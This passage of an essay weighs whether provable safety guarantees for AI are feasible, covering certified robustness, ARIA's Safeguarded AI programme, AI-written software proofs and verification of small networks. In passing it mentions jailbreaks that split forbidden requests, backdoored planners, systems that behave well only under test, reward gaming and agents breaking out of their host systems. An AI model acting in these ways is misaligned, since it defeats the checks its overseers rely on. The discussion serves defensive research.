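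Reward models, the helper models FAR.AI worried about, don't reliably become more robust with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sentence-insertion attacks succeeded more often on the larger models, but the 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust overall.

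One scaling result for vision models looks better, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who searches for a model's worst case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a formula in which a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. The average covers random perturbations, masks, common image corruptions and unusual renderings of objects, which test how well a model handles difficult images.

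As LipNeXt grew from 64 million to 1 billion parameters, its certified accuracy roughly kept pace with its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy gained more percentage points, but certified accuracy grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 31% against 28%. The share of correct answers with a certificate rose from about 57% to 58%.

Practical defences against misuse have improved more clearly. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two of four leading models withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, but added that this "is not a certificate of safety". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave had long been pessimistic about such defences but is now relatively optimistic, partly because developers can monitor a model's reasoning and internal states. These safeguards add checks around the model, so their success doesn't show that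 the model itself has become robust.

### How much of the effort went into proofs

The first premise of the argument is mostly right. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) uses local robustness as a standard example of a property that tools can check formally, and cites the annual verification competition as a way to measure progress. Researchers published bad evaluations of unproven defences despite clear definitions, but certified accuracy is less prone to this problem because a sound certifier never overstates it.

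The second premise needs more qualification. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries by September 2025, and a continuation at Waseda University, which uses a classifier to pick out similar papers, added 2,806 in the following year. These papers cover attacks of many kinds, and most have little to do with proofs, so the total of over 16,000 is not a count of attempts at a proof. Of the roughly 130 papers from August 2026 that the classifier scored at 60% or higher, only four mention certification in their titles, though titles are a crude guide.

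Schwinn and colleagues attribute much of the slow progress to researchers who pursued benchmark scores with improvised defences and evaluated those defences badly, which left later work with little to build on. If they are right, the record partly reflects bad research habits that another field could avoid.

Certification has also succeeded unexpectedly. In the 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that undergraduates could break newly published defences, but named certified robustness on ImageNet as the field's most surprising result. Some of the fastest progress came from reusing a diffusion model built to generate images, which one could not have predicted by counting robustness papers.

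Still, much of the work on unproven defences was an attempt to close the learning gap, which also holds down certified accuracy. Research on training robust networks is therefore relevant even when it contains no proofs, and its limited success counts as evidence for the pessimist.

The third premise depends on what counts as solving the problem. Even at small radii, the best certified accuracies on ImageNet (about 41% for deterministic certificates and 74% for smoothing) are too low for a reliable classifier, so "largely unsolved" is fair. But certified accuracy on ImageNet is still rising, unlike the attacked accuracy that Carlini described.

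### Whether the norm ball is the easier case

The fourth premise combines two claims. One of them, that safety properties are harder to state than local robustness, is certainly true. Defining local robustness takes only a classifier, a distance and a radius, while defining "harmful instructions" requires accounting for context, intent and disagreement between people.

Some safety properties, once stated, may not be harder to prove than robustness. A robustness certificate for an image classifier has to cover every combination of small changes to the image's colour values. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* notes that formal methods for local robustness are limited in either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that may vary. A property of a small controller with five inputs avoids both limits, and it may matter more for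 safety than whether a photograph's label stays the same.

Text may also be an easier case than images in one respect, as Carlini conceded when Gleave asked about it in Vienna. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens. A single ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around a 224×224 photograph contains far more images than that, up to 5^150,528, a number with over 105,000 digits.

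The number of inputs doesn't determine how hard a proof is, though. A Lipschitz certificate covers the whole ball in one run because the network must give similar images similar scores. Text has no equally useful notion of distance, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Carlini's own reservation was that language model defences might be easier to build, but nobody knows how to test them as reliably as image defences.

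Some safety requirements are weaker than robustness because they tolerate harmless mistakes. FAR.AI's essay describes a hypothetical self-driving car that receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. Misleading stickers on road signs can cause its reward model to give 3 for circling the block. An attacker can then waste the passenger's time, but the reward model still scores a crash as the worst outcome. A robustness certificate would have to rule out the circling, while a guarantee against crashes would not. But the example assumes that no sticker can change how the reward model scores a crash, and a guarantee against crashes would require proving that assumption.

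Rando and colleagues consider a similar argument about jailbreaks. The rule that a language model should never explain how to make explosives has no exceptions, so it looks simpler than a classifier's task of labeling some pictures "guacamole" and not others. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into several innocent questions and assemble the answers, and a proof that covers each answer separately would not rule this out.

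The norm ball is therefore easier to define than most safety properties, but proofs about it are not always easier. Of the nine obstacles to higher certified accuracy listed earlier, four would recur in any proof about a neural network and four are specific to norm balls. The argument from the easier case works best for complex properties of large, general-purpose networks, where both the definition and the proof are hard.

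### When AI systems do the proving

The record mostly reflects the labour of human researchers. If AI systems take over much of that work, the next ten years of research could produce far more progress than the last ten did. FAR.AI made this point in 2023, expecting advanced AI to lower the cost of robustness research and businesses to spend much more on it once they depended on vulnerable systems.

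There are early signs of such a change. The runner-up in the 2026 verification competition took two months to build with an AI coding agent, and *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic software verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

Cryptography shows that defenders can gain the advantage after a long run of failures, though not that they will. As FAR.AI recounts, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, and they broke the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, had survived two decades of scrutiny when FAR.AI wrote. Carlini drew the opposite lesson from the same cipher, which became dependable within six years while defences for neural networks kept breaking.

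AI labour helps attackers as well as defenders, but even a much better attacker can't refute a sound certificate. More capable AI could therefore strengthen the case for proofs over testing.

Faster research could reduce the proof gap by producing better architectures, tighter bounds and programs with fewer bugs. The learning gap may shrink more slowly, because closing it takes data and computation as well as ideas. Faster research also wouldn't make NP-complete problems easy in the worst case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The slow human record is therefore a poor guide to how soon researchers will find new methods, but a better guide to which networks and properties will be hard to verify.

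### How far the record should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how these objections affect the conclusion. Let "feasible" mean that researchers will be able to prove useful safety properties of large neural networks within some fixed period. The rule multiplies the odds of feasibility by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(slow record if feasible) ÷ P(slow record if not feasible)

The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates from the literature. Suppose the probability of slow progress in certified robustness is 0.3 if proofs about large networks are feasible and 0.9 if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so observing slow progress divides the odds of feasibility by 3. Someone who began at even odds (50%) should move to 1 to 3 (25%).

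The record is only weak evidence about whether proofs about ordinary software are feasible. Most such proofs don't require analysing a neural network, so a slow record is likely either way. If its probability is 0.8 when the proofs are feasible and 0.9 when they aren't, the ratio is about 0.89, and the same person moves only from 50% to 47%.

| Starting probability of feasibility | After the record: proofs about large networks | After the record: proofs about software |
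|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 47% |
| 80% | 57% | 78% |

The 0.3 is the figure most open to dispute. Anyone who thinks that researchers spent most of their effort on the wrong methods, or that norm balls are unusually hard, should expect a slow record even if proofs about large networks are feasible. Raising the 0.3 to 0.6 changes the ratio to 2/3, and the person who began at 50% ends at 40%. If AI systems will do most of the future proving, the figure should be higher still, because progress could be slow while people do the work and fast later.

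The result also depends on how one describes the evidence. Calling the record "slow" leaves out that researchers have certified a network with 2 billion parameters. Suppose that, given a slow record overall, this achievement had a probability of 0.6 if proofs about large networks are feasible and 0.4 if they are not. Taking it into account multiplies the odds of feasibility by 1.5, so the person who moved from 50% to 25% should now be at 33%.

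## Proving things about outputs and software instead of networks

The warning from certified robustness applies only to safety guarantees that need a proof about a large network, and many proposals don't need one. Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee so that it can cover either the AI system or just its output, and they don't restrict how developers build the system. A network that nobody can interpret may still qualify if a verifier can show that its output is acceptable.

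### What the proposals would verify

Suppose an AI system plans tomorrow's electricity supply for a town. Its plan makes 60 megawatts available from a local plant and 50 from a distant one, over a line that can carry 55. In the world model, demand is between 95 and 105 megawatts. The specification requires enough supply for any demand in that range and no overloaded line. The verifier has to check that 60 + 50 is at least 105 and that 50 is no more than 55. A real grid has thousands of conditions, many of which interact, but none involves the network that wrote the plan, so the check is the same whether that network has two billion parameters or two trillion.

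Checking outputs also guards against backdoors that inspecting the network could miss. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. If the trigger makes the planner propose an overloaded line, the verifier rejects that plan like any other bad plan. However, every new output needs its own proof, and the system needs a safe fallback for when no proof is found.

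Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and require level 8 or above. The threshold follows from their definition, which requires a quantitative guarantee. Testing doesn't provide one, however many cases it covers, because it assumes that later cases will resemble the tested ones. Their example is a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The result suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that estimate may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Testing is even less reliable for a system that can recognise a test, since it might behave well only during tests.

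A second family of proposals replaces the network with ordinary code. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for letting AI systems discover how to do a task, then running only a program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The program could be distilled from the network or written by an AI. For a program that sorts a list, the specification requires that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. Once someone has proved both, nobody needs to trust the network that wrote the program. This works only for tasks that a conventional program can do. Nobody knows how to write a readable program that recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does, so tasks like that still need the network.

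Other researchers keep the network but state the property to be proved for the whole machine that contains it. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. If its camera takes ten pictures a second and an obstacle first comes into view at 60 metres, the camera takes about 17 pictures before the car must brake. Ignoring delays, the car avoids a collision if the network recognises the obstacle in any one of them. That is a much weaker requirement than being right on every picture, and nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like in pixels.

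### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. Someone looking for a 50-step proof might have ten plausible choices at each step, which makes 10⁵⁰ possible lists. A checker only has to confirm that each of the 50 steps in one list follows by the rules.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq use this difference. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. People therefore have to trust the checker, but not the AI system that searched for the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the slogan "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" from one funding call.

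Writing a formal proof can take far more work than checking it, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents took just under two weeks and used about six billion output tokens to translate the proof into Lean, which then checked the result. Because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, a separate program compared the theorem's statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

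Fast checking helps only if the proof is short enough to write down, and proofs about neural networks may not be. If a verifier splits a proof into a billion cases, the checker must go through all of them too. More powerful AI could find a shorter proof faster, but only if one exists.

Software often has short proofs, because programmers write code for reasons that can be restated in a proof. Suppose a program reads a number n between 0 and 255, then copies the next n bytes of a message, one at a time, into a reserved block of memory with positions 0 to 255. If it could write past the end of the block, it would have a common kind of security hole. To prove that it can't, let i be the number of bytes copied so far. At the start i is 0, and the program copies another byte into position i only while i is less than n, so no byte goes to a position higher than 254. This argument covers every possible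 message, including the 256²⁵⁵ different ones of maximum length. If the programmer had reserved only 128 positions, the argument would fail at i = 128, which shows that any message with n greater than 128 would overflow the block.

An optimiser produces the weights of a trained network, and nobody designs them to support a proof. LipNeXt is the exception because its designers chose every layer so that a short argument, that no layer increases distances, would cover the whole network.

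### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, runs the Safeguarded AI programme to develop proofs of this kind. Under its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper", which would let through only what it could show to be safe.

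The programme changed direction in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools, but it abandoned the selection shortly before the application deadline. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Many of the abilities the team would have worked on now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

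Under the second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme cancelled the machine learning strand and moved the £18 million meant for it into the toolkit. The thesis also gives a political reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now pays for tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs, and for applications of those tools, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet instead of dedicated wires. This has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified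 components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter. Later applications could include computer hardware, medical devices and energy-grid balancing.

Dalrymple expects the tools to be useful for training AI as well. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem. This is much harder to do with a proof checker, which accepts only solutions proven correct in every case the specification covers.

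The reasons for the change are unrelated to the difficulty of certifying neural networks. The first thesis relied on gatekeepers and the second puts software first, so slow progress in certified robustness on ImageNet would have been a poor reason to expect either to fail. However, Ammann also wants the toolkit to handle physical systems with neural controllers, and the scaling record is relevant to those.

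### Software proofs in 2026

People verified software long before AI systems could, but they did it slowly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) uses seL4 as the human benchmark, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 10,000 lines per person-year.

The most extensive result so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test feeds data into a library at a particular point. The collaboration converted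 these existing tests into formal specifications automatically, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points and every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program uses memory it shouldn't, as in the overflow above. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code to be checked as it runs. The number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits, so each proof covers far more inputs than a norm ball contains images.

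The proofs concern compiled machine code, so they would catch errors the compiler introduced. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. That figure exaggerates the saving, since a person would probably have looked for shorter proofs, but even a hundredth of it would have been more work than anyone was likely to put into these libraries.

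The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. According to OpenNET, one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also proved a stronger property of one program, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

A guarantee for one entry point doesn't cover the rest of the library, and a program that exits normally may still return a wrong answer. The choice of machine matters too. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) notes that the verified programs use musl, a compact version of the standard C library, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger version. Before a simple C program starts its own work, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct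 instructions as musl on RISC-V. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in musl and 316 in the glibc version that Leip's team had to analyse.

Leip's team, from two security companies, has begun to close that gap. They proved how every run of one small x86 program ends if it gets through start-up, and proved limits on what the program can do if it doesn't. Their proof assumes a specific processor and an operating system on which the program's requests for memory never fail. The work took about six weeks, including modeling the processor.

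Google's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved much richer properties of software on ARM processors. It verified the main software library behind the Signal messaging app without modifying the library's code. The proofs cover forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if someone later steals a user's keys, and post-compromise security, which restores secrecy after a break-in. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people must trust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours. Nobody has to read the proofs, which would take about 16 working years at the same speed, because Lean checks them.

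These results are direct evidence about software proofs and should count for far more than an inference from image classifiers. The more useful questions now are which programs are worth verifying and what to prove about them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes the same shift among software engineers but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

### Where neural networks come back

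A verifier can check a plan, program or proof written by a neural network without analysing the network. But if the finished system relies on a network to see, steer, predict or recognise the things its specification refers to, the verifier has to analyse that network too.

In the braking example, the proof for the whole car assumes that the network recognises the obstacle in at least one of 17 pictures. If it misses 10% of pictures and the misses are independent, the probability of missing all 17 is 10⁻¹⁷. If every miss has the same cause, such as a misleading sticker on the obstacle, the probability is 10%. Dalrymple and colleagues note that multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts is valid only if the failures are independent. A robustness certificate for each picture wouldn't prove the assumption, because pictures of an approaching object differ from one another by far more than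 any radius that researchers can certify. The requirement on the network is weaker than before, but someone still has to show that the network meets it.

Neural controllers raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Engineers often prove that a system is stable with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state. If the number falls at every step, the system settles where the number is lowest. Suppose a controller responds to an error of x degrees with a correction u(x), so that the new error is x + u(x), and take the size of the error as the Lyapunov function. At an error of 4 degrees, the correction must lie between −8 and 0. If u is a neural network, the verifier must prove a condition like this for every x, so it has to bound the network's output over whole ranges of inputs. Interval bounds can be too loose here for the same reason as in image classifiers.

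But a controller usually has few inputs, so a verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the input range into small boxes. Splitting five inputs into ten parts each gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check one by one. Splitting each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image into just two parts gives a number of boxes with 925 digits. Ammann acknowledges that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. The programme's alternative is to train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function, because checking such a certificate is much easier than finding it. The check still involves the controller as well as the second network, so its difficulty depends on the size of both and on how many inputs they have.

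World models and specifications can contain networks too. Dalrymple and colleagues rank both by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carries hidden assumptions | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models, tested against human ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
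| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts |
| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

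Even if an AI system writes a level 3 world model, the result is a set of equations or a program that people can read, and checking a plan against it requires no proof about a network. With a level 1 simulator, the verifier has to bound a large network's predictions over every condition the plan might meet, and research on certified robustness has made slow progress on that kind of calculation.

A level 4 specification might require that a robot arm never come within half a metre of a person, and rely on a network to detect where people are. A verifier can prove that the arm keeps its distance from every person the network detects, regardless of how the network works internally. But if the network misses someone in a patterned coat, the arm can hit them without violating anything the verifier proved. Ruling this out requires a claim about the network's outputs across many pictures of people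 in many kinds of clothing.

Developers who build a network into the finished system can treat it as a black box, in which case the guarantee is only as good as the network, or they can try to prove something about it and run into the obstacles already described. Those obstacles are much the same whether the network labels photographs or locates people. They matter much more in some applications than in others. A firewall needs no neural network, and a grid planner can work with equations, but a household robot has to perceive its surroundings.

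### Verified software and general AI

Even if software verification succeeded completely, the main problem might remain unsolved. Hatfield-Dodds, who regards the weights of large models as impossible to reason about formally, thinks verified software is useful but no substitute for making general AI systems safe.

ARIA's own Keystone project, described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, illustrates the objection. Its researchers are trying to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software saves time by, for example, storing the memory of a conversation in small blocks and reusing work when two prompts begin the same way. A mistake in such code could corrupt an answer or mix up two users' data. The researchers aim to prove that the fast version computes the same function as a simple description of the model. That proof would not show that the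 model's answers are safe, so a verified server would still deliver instructions for making a bomb if the model produced them.

The usual reply is that secure software limits what an unsafe model can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, warns that AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. It argues that proofs can eliminate whole classes of weakness at once, and that an agent would have far fewer openings even if only the parts that people can define formally were secured. This addresses the risk of a model breaking out of those systems well, but it doesn't address harm through a permitted channel, such as a conversation.

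Some supporters of formal methods largely accept the objection. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a LessWrong post, calls proofs about the learned component itself a "nonstarter" and recommends hardening infrastructure instead. It compares this approach to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, a common safety engineering image for imperfect layers of defence whose holes don't line up. A proof can make one layer solid, but the defence as a whole still has holes. On this view, certified robustness is irrelevant to the plan, but the plan would provide much less than a guarantee of safe AI.

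Dalrymple and colleagues' reply is more ambitious, because their gatekeeper would constrain the general AI system itself. If such a system can act only through plans that pass the verifier, its motives and inner workings matter much less. How widely this applies depends on how much useful work people can confine to domains with a good world model and a formal specification. Electricity supply is a plausible candidate, but a general assistant that talks to people about anything is not, at least for now.

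ARIA's change of direction weakens that reply in practice, because the programme no longer expects timely agreement on gatekeepers. Its current plan also depends more on general AI being safe than the slogan about trust suggests. Ammann lists as open questions whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030 and how much AI agents can help with formal methods, which depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A checker can reject a bad proof from an uncooperative model, but it can't make the model look for a good one or write a specification that reflects what people want.

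The general assistant also shows why some researchers keep going back to proving things about the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the world that a robust specification would need an extremely detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which needs far less knowledge of the world. But verifying that would require reliably identifying the chatbot's beliefs, which are somewhere inside the network.

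## Proving other properties of neural networks

Nobody can yet verify what a chatbot believes, but researchers have proved properties of neural networks other than robustness within a norm ball. If those proofs scaled much better than robustness certificates, the record of certified robustness would be a poor guide to guaranteed safe AI, even where safety depends on a proof about a network.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

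ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify a prototype of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

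Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each over a physically meaningful region of inputs. One is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another is that the advice is a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the region, so it doesn't need a test set or a conventional radius. Earlier testers had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but the network could still have failed in encounters between the simulated ones.

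The verification program extends linear programming to handle ReLU neurons. It allows neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, corrects them one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when a neuron needs repeated correction. For one property, the program needed only 1.5 million splits to finish checking 41 of the 45 networks, although the neurons in a single network have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations. That still took about 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

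Some properties were false. One counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown. Another property failed on 35 networks, but this behaviour proved acceptable.

Verification programs have become much faster since then. The ten properties give 186 queries, because four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs in the 2026 competition settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records many times between a few seconds and a minute. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three programs ran on machines with graphics processors. However, the networks are still the ones from 2017, so these results don't show progress on larger networks.

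Wide regions are also harder to verify than small norm balls. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks, in the ℓ∞ norm. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at a radius of 0.1. They could prove a global form of robustness, which limits how far the scores can differ between any two nearby inputs, only for small networks. That proof requires two copies of the network and covers the whole input space.

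To prove that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, someone would have to combine the proofs about the advice with a model of how the aircraft move, as Katz and colleagues suggested.

Similar methods can be applied to text if the proof leaves out most of the system. The 2026 competition included 1,080 queries about two small safety filters. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other handles medical questions. Each filter has about 4,200 parameters and receives 30 numbers, produced by a separate language model, that summarise a sentence. To create a query, the researchers summarised several versions of one sentence, with misspellings or different wording, and found the smallest box containing the results. The filter must classify every point in that box correctly.

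Two programs settled every query, proving 418 and refuting 662. But the proofs cover only the filter. If another wording of the sentence has a summary outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it, and nobody has verified where the language model will place the summaries of new wordings.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 single-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy is 99.92%. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which is a much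 broader claim than a certificate for one norm ball.

The transformer learned to give each number a weight, called attention, that grows about 3.4-fold whenever the number rises by one, and to copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the input 38, 39, 40, 41, the weights are roughly 1, 3.4, 11.8 and 40.8, so 41 receives about 71% of the attention and becomes the answer.

The longest proof doesn't use this explanation and runs the transformer on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 50, 30, 12, 7. A mixture of 30 and 12 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. If the transformer is right on every sequence made from 50, 7 and 30, and on every sequence made from 50, 7 and 12, it is also right on the original. The shorter proof therefore has to cover only three numbers at a time: the largest, the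 last and one other.

Even shorter proofs consider two numbers at a time. They use the worst case for each part of the calculation separately, which can be far too pessimistic. For example, suppose one term adds 10y to the correct answer's lead and another subtracts 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The two always cancel out, but their lowest values taken separately are 0 and −10, so the proof can guarantee only −10. That bound combines y = 0 in one term with y = 1 in the other, which can't happen. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the shared part of the second term into the first before finding the lowest values.

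The table shows results for four of their 102 proof strategies. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the guarantee.

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
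| Two at a time, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof that considers three numbers at a time gives up less than 5 points of accuracy but needs about four million times fewer operations. It would also scale well on this task. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, but this proof would need only about six times as many operations.

When Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further, they ran into a problem they call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in it is about 600 times stronger than the next. Replacing the whole table with that pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each of the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless. Interval bounds become too wide in deep networks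 for a similar reason.

The method also requires someone to understand the network first, and these transformers lack the layers of ordinary neurons found in full language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that used compact proofs, but it presents the proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee.

### Estimates in place of proofs

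The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, funded the work on compact proofs but drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. Its 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions that don't affect its behaviour. Showing that no harmful interaction exists means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time.

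The proposed alternative, a heuristic explanation, assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best guess on that basis. Suppose the correct answer leads by 30 points, and 100 small errors can each add or subtract 1. A proof has to allow for a total error of −100, so it can't guarantee that the correct answer stays ahead. If the errors are independent, their total is usually within about 10 of zero, and the chance of losing the whole lead is about 0.2%. The center used this kind of reasoning to estimate the accuracy of the transformers that find the largest number, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were.

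Surprise accounting measures how good such an explanation is by adding up, in bits, how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. The center's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases.

- Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.
- One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.
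- The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing this pattern, including the final OR, costs 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

The full explanation is a proof, but the partial one is not. It makes the result less surprising without ruling out a FALSE output.

The center's recent research compares such estimates with random sampling, the usual way to measure a network's average behaviour. A single ReLU neuron shows how an estimate can be more accurate than sampling. If the neuron's weighted sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one line of algebra shows that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

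*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) extends this idea to whole networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the input distribution and approximates the distribution of each layer's values in turn, without running the network on any input. It tracks averages, correlations and, when more precision is needed, how the values depart from a normal distribution.

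For networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε², while their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε². The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough error target, but their experiments used ReLU networks. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although the unoptimised program often took longer to run.

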